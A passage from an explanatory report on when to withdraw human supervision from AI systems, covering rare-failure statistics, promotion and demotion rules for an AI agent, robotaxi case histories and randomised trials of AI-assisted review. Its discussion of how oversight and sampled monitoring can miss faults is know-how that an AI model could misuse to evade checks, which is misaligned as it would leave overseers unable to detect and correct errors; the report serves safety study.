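Here b is the number of cases in each cluster, and ρ measures how similar cases in the same cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than cases from different clusters) to 1 (identical). If a record of 250 prescriptions has four per patient and ρ is 0.2, D is 1.6. The record is equivalent to about 156 independent cases, and the limit rises from 1.2% to 1.9%.

### Failures too rare to test for

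For the most serious failures, the required number of cases is impractical. US drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

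That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common, so a few million miles without one would be enough.

In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman called the calculation dated because researchers have since found more reasons why such mileage may not prove a car is safe. His objection makes the problem harder.

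Aviation has even stricter requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli found one theoretical exception, for systems that make few decisions and that engineers can test much faster than they operate. If a program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall to 1.3 years. An agent that handles refunds is closer to this kind of program than to flight-control software. But someone would have to check more than 400 million answers, and that would be the bottleneck.

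Fixing errors as they appear doesn't close the gap either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyses test data from a military-style command and control system. After the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After the 130th, the ratio was 70. Testing exposes frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less.

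Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record implies for someone who starts with no opinion about the system. After any period without a failure, the chance of another equally long period without one is only 50%. For a longer period, the chance is the length of the clean record divided by the combined length of both periods. After 250 clean cases, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean is 20% (250/1,250). To be more confident than that, people need good reasons to trust the system before it starts.

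### Using what people already know

Bayesian inference combines test results with beliefs people held before the test. It usually requires a probability for every possible error rate, and few people could justify beliefs that detailed. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that people can justify, and uses the worst case for everything else.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an example. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and they are certain that it fails at most once in a thousand. The chance of failure on the next use could then be as high as:

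0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the rate the engineers claimed. Nearly all the risk comes from the 1% chance that they are wrong, so lowering the claimed rate below one in a billion would hardly reduce it.

Safe operation reduces this risk because a very unreliable system would probably have failed already. In another example, people are 80% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. After 1,000 uses without a failure, they can put the chance of failure on the next use at no more than about one in 10,000. That takes far fewer cases than the rule of three requires, partly because people were already fairly confident in the system, and partly because the result is an average over possible failure rates, which is a weaker claim than a 95% limit.

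The same researchers had already applied the method to staged deployment in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). They start with a single belief about how likely the system is to have no fault that could cause a serious error. They then calculate how much longer a system with a clean record can operate with a 95% chance of no serious error.

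For a small example, suppose engineers are 82% sure that an agent has no such fault, and it then completes 250 clean cases. Imagine 100 agents that looked equally good at the start:

1. On average, 82 have no dangerous fault and 18 do.
2. In the worst case, each faulty agent makes a serious error in about 0.3% of cases. It then has a 48% chance of completing 250 cases without one.
3. About 8.6 of the 18 faulty agents therefore pass, along with all 82 good ones, so 90.6 agents have clean records.
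4. Over the next 250 cases, about 4.5 of the faulty agents that passed make a serious error. That is 5% of the 90.6.

No other error rate gives a worse result, because a higher one would have exposed more of the faulty agents in the first 250 cases and a lower one would cause fewer failures in the next 250. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident without knowing the faulty agents' true error rate.

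The further the system goes beyond its record, the more initial confidence it needs:

| Further cases, compared with the clean record | After 250 clean cases | Initial confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 50 | 50% |
| Half | 125 | 72% |
| The same number | 250 | 82% |
| Five times | 1,250 | 92% |
| 100 times | 25,000 | 95% |

In the last row, people must already be 95% confident to end up 95% confident, so the record adds almost nothing. For Utah's original step from 250 patients to another 1,000, they would need to start out about 91% confident.

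The calculation assumes that someone notices every serious error. If reviewers catch only half, 250 apparently clean cases provide about as much evidence as 125 cases in which every serious error would be noticed. Another 250 cases would then be twice as many as the effective record, and the initial confidence needed would rise from 82% to 88%.

A growing fleet also uses up the allowance faster. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five self-driving vehicles safely for two years and starts with 92% confidence. Its record would support another ten years with the same five vehicles. If it adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts about ten months, although further safe operation extends it. Starting with three new vehicles a month keeps the allowance from falling below about 15 months. Software can spread much faster than vehicles, so a promotion should cover a set number of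 cases rather than a period of time.

### What the method cannot justify

The initial confidence has to come from outside the calculation, and people often have too much of it. Bishop and colleagues give the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket. Such rockets' control systems go through expensive development and checking, yet this one was certain to destroy the rocket.

A company might base its confidence on earlier systems it built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, after n successes in a row, someone with no other information would give the next system a chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Four earlier agents without a dangerous fault would therefore support a confidence of 83%, just enough for the example above. It would take 18 to support 95%. Both figures assume that the new agent is similar to the old ones and that the company would know if one of the old ones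 had a dangerous fault.

It is hard to justify 82% confidence that an agent built on a large language model has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues accept that such confidence is generally implausible for complex machine-learning systems, but suggest it may be reasonable for a simple safety monitor in a controlled environment, such as a device that stops a vehicle in a mine. For the customer-service agent, the equivalent would be a spending cap enforced by ordinary software. A company could be very confident that no refund will exceed $40, even if it is much less confident in the agent's judgment.

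They also allow people to start by believing that the error rate is very low instead of zero. That works while serious errors remain unlikely over the whole period, but it stops working as the number of cases grows.

Even with strong prior confidence that a system is safe, showing that failures are very rare takes a lot of testing. According to the 2022 paper, conservative Bayesian inference could reduce the 275 million miles of test driving to 69 million, but only with 90% confidence before the test that the cars are 100 times safer than the target.

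The method also requires future cases to resemble past ones. Safe driving in summer, for example, is little evidence that a system can drive safely on ice. After a single serious error, the organisation can no longer believe that the system has no dangerous fault, so it cannot continue with this method and has to start again with a different calculation.

### What survives an update

A new model, prompt or tool can raise or lower the error rate. Even a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix could do.

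The safest policy is to restart the count after every update. But if an agent handles 100 account deletions a month and its developer updates it monthly, the count will never get past about 100. An organisation could instead keep the whole record, which Bishop and colleagues consider reasonable if it can convincingly show that the update made the system no less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes more recent work on combining evidence from before and after a change, an approach that is most useful when there is little new evidence.

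When a task consists of a single decision, replaying old cases on the new version can preserve much of the old version's record. Suppose the old version completed 2,000 refund requests without a serious error, and the new version makes the same decision in 1,960 of them. Experts then have to check only the 40 decisions that changed. If they find no serious errors, the new version has made none on the same 2,000 requests.

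This doesn't work if developers used those requests to build or tune the new version. It also repeats any errors that the original reviewers missed and, like shadow mode, is a poor test of long conversations. Live cases therefore still matter, especially for tasks where an error could do serious harm.

### A promotion rule

A company could combine these calculations into a rule with five steps, which it should write down before the trial starts.

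**1. Set a threshold for each severity tier.** The threshold is the highest rate of serious errors the company can accept. For refunds, a serious error might be paying the wrong person, while a mistake of a few cents wouldn't count. The table uses the rule of three and assumes that reviewers catch half of the serious errors:

| Tier | Task | Highest acceptable rate | Clean cases needed | Time needed |
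|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Refund $40 | 1% | 600 | 2 days, at 10,000 a month |
| Medium | Change a delivery address | 0.1% | 6,000 | 6 months, at 1,000 a month |
| High | Delete a business account | 0.01% | 60,000 | 50 years, at 100 a month |

The agent's track record will never justify removing prior review for deletions, so the company should either keep that review or make deletions less dangerous. For example, it could keep deleted accounts recoverable for 30 days, which would move most deletions to a lower tier.

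**2. Only independent cases should count.** Several requests from the same customer should count as one. Two days of refunds might all come from a single sales event, so the company should also set a minimum period, such as a month, and a minimum number of cases for each group that could go wrong in a different way.

**3. The test should be sequential.** Managers will want to look at the results before the count is complete, and some will be tempted to restart it after each error. Repeated restarts would eventually get almost any system promoted. An agent that makes a serious error in 1.2% of cases has only a 5% chance of completing 250 cases without one on the first attempt. If managers restart the count after each error, the agent will complete 250 in a row after about 1,600 cases on average.

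A sequential test lets managers check after every case because it sets the stopping points in advance. Suppose the company wants to promote agents with a serious-error rate of 0.2% or less and hold back those with 1% or more. With perfect reviewers, it could keep score like this:

- Start at zero.
- Add 1 point for each clean case and subtract 200 for each serious error.
- Promote the agent if the score reaches 360.
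- Stop the trial and send the agent back for changes if the score falls to −280.

These numbers come from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test compares how likely the agent's record would be under two error rates, 1% and 0.2%. An agent with a 1% rate has about a 5% chance of promotion, and one with a 0.2% rate has at most a 10% chance of being sent back. An agent with no serious errors needs 360 cases for promotion, compared with 300 under the rule of three, but an agent that makes one can still earn promotion after 560 clean cases. Two errors in the first 120 cases would stop the trial.

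**4. The company should correct for the catch rate.** If reviewers catch half of the serious errors, it should double the penalty to 400 and the stopping points to 720 and −560. If it isn't sure of the catch rate, it should use the low end of the plausible range.

**5. The company decides how much of the record to keep after an update.** For a minor change, such as new wording in a reply, it could keep the record if a replay reveals no new serious errors. After a change of model, it could keep half of a low-tier record, a fraction chosen by judgment rather than derived mathematically, but require at least 300 new live cases. In higher tiers, it could start again from zero.

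## Withdrawing the supervisor, and restoring supervision after a fault

An organisation that removes a supervisor loses its main way of detecting and stopping errors. It needs other ways to notice a fault, and a plan for bringing the supervisor back. Robotaxi companies have the longest public record of doing both.

### How Waymo removed the driver

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, removed the human supervisors from its cars in stages. The table lists these stages alongside the permits that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues.

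| Stage | When Waymo reached it | California permit | What the stage adds to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety driver sits at the wheel | From 2009, as a Google project | Testing with a driver | How often the driver has to take over |
| Employees ride with nobody at the wheel | Phoenix, 2017 | Driverless testing | How the car copes when nobody on board can take over |
| Invited members of the public ride | Phoenix, 2019 | Driverless testing | How ordinary passengers behave |
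| Anyone can ride | Phoenix, 2020 | Deployment | Enough miles to estimate how often people get hurt |
| The service adds cities and freeways | Public freeway rides from November 2025 | Deployment, in areas the DMV has approved | Unfamiliar roads and higher speeds |

Waymo goes back to an earlier stage when conditions change. Its employees began riding without a driver on Phoenix's freeways in January 2024, more than three years after the company opened its service on the city's ordinary streets to everyone. Waymo was also cautious in California. It received the state's first permit to test without a safety driver in October 2018, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). It kept those test cars to parts of five towns and said it would widen the area as it gained confidence.

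Waymo uses a safety case to decide when a car is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Waymo's 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* covers dangers from the car's design, its driving behaviour and the way the company runs the service. Before a release, the evidence is mostly predictions based on simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving. Once the cars are in service, Waymo compares those predictions with what happens on the road.

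Waymo applies the same kind of argument at each stage, but the evidence has to fit the new conditions, so an argument for quiet suburban streets wouldn't cover a freeway. The paper doesn't set a separate threshold for each stage, and without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell how much evidence the company required before it removed the driver.

Developers can check the results after withdrawing the supervisor. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with far fewer injury crashes than it estimates human drivers would have had. It describes these figures as a retrospective check, separate from the safety case.

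### What California requires

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. For cars, each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles. The company must also submit a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations. A robotaxi service needs separate approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

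The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of streets where it operates. At that rate, a driver would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car with three times that injury crash rate would still have a 57% chance. The requirement ensures that a company has some experience, but most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

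Few companies get through all the stages. According to the California State Assembly, thirty-six hold a permit to test with a driver, six have received a permit to test without a driver, and three have received a permit to deploy without a driver.

### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor. In January 2026 it began offering rides in "a few" cars without one. By then it had reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

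The trade news site Electrek estimated that the cars had driven roughly 800,000 paid miles and crashed once every 57,000 miles. Grzelewski (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* that this is nearly four times the crash rate Tesla gives for human drivers.

Tesla hadn't published a mileage total for the period, so Electrek estimated it by extending an earlier company figure. Paid miles may also leave out driving without a passenger. If a third of all driving was empty, the true total would be 1.2 million miles and the rate one crash every 86,000 miles. Even if the mileage is exactly right, 14 crashes is such a small number that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

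Minor contacts also distort comparisons with human drivers. Robotaxi companies must report any contact that causes property damage, however slight, while most statistics on human drivers include only crashes that reach the police. Two of Tesla's reports from December and January describe cars backing into objects at 1 and 2 mph, which a human driver might never report. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. NHTSA estimates that 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes go unreported, which would make the true number two and a half times the recorded number. Comparing only injury crashes reduces this problem, although some of those go unreported too.

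The monitors distort the figures in the opposite direction. When a monitor stops a car just before it hits something, there is no crash to report. Suppose the software caused five of the 14 crashes, other drivers caused the rest, and the monitors prevented 80% of the crashes the software would otherwise have caused. Without monitors, the software would have caused 25 crashes, for a total of 34, or one every 24,000 miles. The crash reports alone can't show how accurate this estimate is.

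In a 2020 paper on its Phoenix driving, Waymo got round this by simulating what would have happened each time a safety driver took over. Over about 6.1 million miles, it counted 18 actual contacts and 29 that occurred only in simulation. The simulated contacts are uncertain, but including them gives a better estimate of the software's own contact rate than ignoring the takeovers would.

By mid-2026 Tesla's crash total had reached only 18, but it was operating very few cars. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* counted 31 in active use, 14 of them without a monitor. Tesla had also published the crash descriptions it had previously withheld. In many of these crashes, another driver had rear-ended or sideswiped the Tesla, so the early crash rate probably made the software look worse than it was. By July there were four more crash reports.

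On 3 September Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car without a permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car as meeting federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the regulator began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's petition file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes. Cybercabs had been in eight crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), but calculating a crash rate would also require the cars' mileage.

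Supervision is also harder to restore in the Cybercab, which has no driving controls. If a fault appears in an ordinary car, the company can put a safety driver back at the wheel the next day. With a Cybercab, it would have to fit controls, rely on remote staff or take the car off the road.

### The people who stay involved

Rider-only cars still have remote human help. California has required a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator since 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The state's 2026 rules add training and licensing standards for remote staff and distinguish remote drivers, who control the car, from remote assistants.

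Waymo mostly uses remote assistance. When the software can't determine what to do, for example at a blocked road, it requests help from a person, who can answer a question or suggest a path while the software continues to drive. Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car themselves. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that one of them took over a car that had stopped on a dead-end street in Houston, steered it up a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Two earlier Tesla crashes also involved remote intervention. The crash rate for a "driverless" service therefore includes some human errors and leaves out some software errors that people corrected.

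A safety driver can intervene whenever something looks wrong, but a remote assistant usually gets involved only after the car detects that it needs help. A car that fails to detect a closed lane won't request help with it.

Remote assistants also share their time among many cars. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds. About four assistants will be busy on average, so ten should normally be enough. If every car asks at once, however, ten assistants will need 50 minutes to clear the queue. Waymo had a similar problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Its cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but some asked staff for confirmation first, and the requests piled up. Nearly 1,600 cars stalled, according to Walford.

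### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The public learned of the crash immediately but of the dragging only later. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it only part of the video, which Cruise denied. In a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted filing a false report that left out the dragging.

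On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. Cruise could still test with a driver, so the suspension returned it to the first stage. Cruise never regained those permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024.

An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. Supervised testing was unlikely to expose this fault. Crashes very rarely leave someone trapped under a car, and a safety driver who had just hit a pedestrian would almost certainly have kept the car still, preventing the dangerous manoeuvre. Supervision hides this kind of fault particularly well because it concerns what a system does after a person would have taken over. Engineers have to look for such faults in simulation or on a closed track.

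### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation that October, and Waymo said it had finished updating its software on 17 November. Waymo filed a formal recall on 10 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The recall was a software update, and the cars kept driving without supervision.

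The update didn't solve the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles and said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

That doesn't prove the update had no effect. Waymo's service was growing and people had started looking for violations, so most incidents could have come after the update even if the rate per mile fell. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, but few school buses run in the summer and a citation depends on someone seeing the violation.

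Several things could explain why earlier stages missed the fault. The cars sometimes passed a bus after slowing or stopping, so a test that checked only whether they stopped would have recorded a success. School buses also run for only a few hours on school days. The recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so crash statistics from even hundreds of millions of miles wouldn't have revealed the problem. Waymo needed to count illegal passes of school buses to find it.

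California has since created a way to collect such cases. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech.

### Losing the freeways

California's most recent demotion of Waymo applied only to freeways. The company had paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Freeway rides resumed later in the year.

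On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California DMV barred the company from driverless operation on the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five metropolitan areas where it offered them. It still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests its cars on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

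The DMV can restrict where, how fast and in what weather a service operates, and how many cars it runs. It reasonably used that power to stop the dangerous task, freeway driving, without closing Waymo's whole service. Waymo's strong overall record was little reason to keep its cars on freeways, because its published comparison with human drivers uses crash rates from ordinary streets.

But the earlier return to freeways had come too soon. The DMV said the November incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions from May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV now requires Waymo to show that its corrections work before the cars can return. Later in November, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars without a final fix, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

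### What a sample would miss

When a car drives into a construction zone, people see it and some can film it, but most AI systems work where nobody is watching. If an update makes the hypothetical customer-service agent occasionally refund the wrong person, the company may have to rely on its sampled review alone to find the errors.

Suppose the agent handles 2,000 cases a month and a new fault affects 0.5% of them, or about ten. As in the earlier example of a repeated mistake, a random 5% sample, or 100 cases, has only about a 39% chance of including a faulty one (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Doubling the sample to 10% raises the chance to about 63%. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise every faulty case they see. If they recognise half, the 0.5% in the calculation becomes 0.25%:

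| Share of cases reviewed | Chance that the sample includes a faulty case | Chance that reviewers catch one in the first month | Average wait until they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 22% | 4.5 months |
| 10% | 63% | 39% | 2.5 months |
| 25% | 92% | 71% | 1.4 months |

With a 5% sample, the agent will make about 45 such errors on average before reviewers catch one. To have a 95% chance of catching one, reviewers would have to check about 1,200 cases, which would take a year. That may be acceptable for $40 refunds, but not for errors that could injure someone. Doctronic's final phase in Utah would rely on a similarly small sample.

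Reviewing more cases all the time is expensive, but faults often arrive with an update. The company could review every case for the first two weeks after each update, then return to reviewing 5%. That would cover about 1,000 cases and give reviewers a 92% chance of catching the fault, even if they recognise only half of the faulty cases. This extra review wouldn't help with faults that appear later, for example because customers have started asking for something new. To catch those, the company needs to use complaints, automatic checks and a larger sample of unusual cases.

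### A plan for demotion

The company should write its plan before it withdraws supervision, because managers who have just reassigned the reviewers have a reason to explain away bad news. The plan needs to cover five questions.

1. What triggers a demotion? For severe errors, one confirmed case should be enough. For lesser ones, the company has to choose a number. Suppose the agent changes 1,000 delivery addresses a month, and the company accepts one serious error per 1,000. If it demotes the agent after three errors in a month, an agent at exactly the accepted rate will be demoted in about 8% of months. An agent that has become five times worse will be demoted in about 88%. Lowering the trigger to two errors raises those figures to 26% and 96%. The lower trigger makes sense when a needless demotion costs only a few hours of review. These figures assume that the company learns of every error,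 so a company that relies on a small sample needs a lower trigger still. Near misses and rule violations should count too, since the school-bus fault produced no reported collisions.

2. What does the agent lose? The demotion should cover every task that could share the fault, and no more if the cause is clear. If the agent misreads addresses, it can probably keep answering questions about opening hours. If nobody knows the cause, the company should restrict everything above the lowest severity tier until someone does.

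3. Who does the work instead? At three minutes each, 10,000 refunds a month take 500 hours, which is a full-time job for three or four people. If the company has moved those people elsewhere and they have forgotten the procedure, a return to human review exists only on paper. Staff should handle all refunds themselves for a day every few months, to show that they still can. If there aren't enough of them, the plan can include a slower fallback, such as a lower spending cap and a queue for larger refunds.

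4. Who can stop it? The plan should name one person, and a deputy for nights and holidays, who can restrict the agent without anyone's permission. That person's pay shouldn't depend on how much work the agent does. Anyone else should be able to raise the alarm. California gives some of this authority to outsiders, since local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. The company should also practise the stop, because a switch that nobody has tried may not work.

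5. What must happen before the agent gets its authority back? Engineers should reproduce the fault, show that the new version no longer has it, and search past cases for errors that nobody noticed at the time. The agent should then return to supervised operation and build a new record on the kind of case that went wrong. For a fault that affects 0.5% of cases, another 100 clean cases would prove little, since even an unrepaired agent would have a 61% chance of completing them. If the same fault comes back, the company should require more evidence than it did the first time, because its engineers have already been wrong once about having fixed it.

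## What controlled trials show about matching human review to risk

Utah's agreement rates have no comparison group, and the users in Anthropic's study of flagged coding sessions chose their own mode. Randomised trials avoid these problems because chance decides which cases get which kind of review. They could test three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Within a single task, people can safely give less attention to cases that look low-risk and more to those that look high-risk.
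- AI advice helps clinicians who keep the final say.
- Starting a system on low-severity tasks makes its later use on high-severity tasks safer.

A large Swedish trial supports matching human attention to risk, and two Kenyan studies tested AI advice. None of the three tested whether starting with low-severity tasks helps later.

### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported reading.

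Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an analysis of the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1–9, and two read each scan that scored 10, so the software never cleared a scan by itself. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

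Most of the cancers found in the AI group were in the small share of scans with the top score:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Women screened | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Even if a second radiologist had doubled the number of cancers found in the lowest band, it would have taken 30,464 extra readings to find six more.

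The researchers could have stopped the trial at this point if AI-supported reading had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the full trial, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

### Why interval cancers are a better test than agreement

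An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*.

As in a silent trial, the software and the radiologist can agree because both missed a cancer. Counting interval cancers reveals many of these shared errors, because the missed cancers later cause symptoms or are found in some other way.

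Judging AI software by its agreement with radiologists can mislead. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, so its agreement with radiologists improved. But it still gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed.

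Detection rates can also be misleading, because screening may find cancers that would never have caused harm. In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, screening found 60 in situ cancers in the AI group and 38 in the other group. These cancers haven't spread into surrounding tissue, and some never become dangerous.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the interval-cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026):

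| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates in the first row amount to roughly 82 and 93 women. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the scheme narrowly passed, but the trial doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

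The 20% margin could also allow a much larger percentage rise in missed cancers, because many interval cancers were invisible or absent at the last screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier scan. If a quarter of those under standard reading were catchable, that would be 0.44 per 1,000 women. An 18% rise in all interval cancers would add 0.32 per 1,000, and if missed signs caused the whole rise, catchable misses would increase by 72%. That is unlikely, since AI-supported reading found more cancers overall, but the interval-cancer figures alone can't rule it out.

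### What MASAI leaves open

In MASAI, the AI group had fewer human readings, but its radiologists also saw the software's scores and marks, which may have made up for the missing second reader. Lång and colleagues hoped that a high score would make radiologists more suspicious and that a low one would prevent false alarms. The trial therefore supports the two changes together, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from matching attention to risk.

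A cleaner trial would give every radiologist the software's help and vary only which scans get a second reader. Second readers would read the highest-scoring scans in one group and the same number of randomly chosen scans in the other. The MASAI team's approach is less direct. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the team is running the software on the standard group's scans to compare how radiologists did on low-risk and high-risk scans with and without its help.

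The score also differs from a severity tier because it estimates how likely a scan is to show cancer, not how much harm a miss would do. A company that reviews every account deletion but only a sample of refunds is sorting by harm. MASAI is good evidence for concentrating review where problems are likely, but only indirect evidence for concentrating it where errors would be harmful.

All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists might come to rely on the software too much over time. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

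### An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks the clinician's work. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built it on a model from OpenAI, which funded the study and took part in the analysis. The tool reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can ignore its advice.

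Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors, especially after the first month:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction afterwards |
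|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda had let clinicians use the tool as they liked, and many ignored it. Penda discovered this by also running the tool for the other group of clinicians with its alerts hidden. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert.

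In March, Penda began coaching clinicians individually, telling them how they ranked at resolving red alerts, and having respected colleagues promote the tool. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda had also fixed slow software during the first month, so the coaching may not explain the whole drop.

A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool, which was running in shadow mode and had produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. An infant with low oxygen also died in the group with the tool, early in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen. Penda judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had used the tool correctly. A hospital that runs a system in shadow mode needs to decide beforehand whether any warning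 is serious enough to show to clinicians.

The physicians who rated the visits saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

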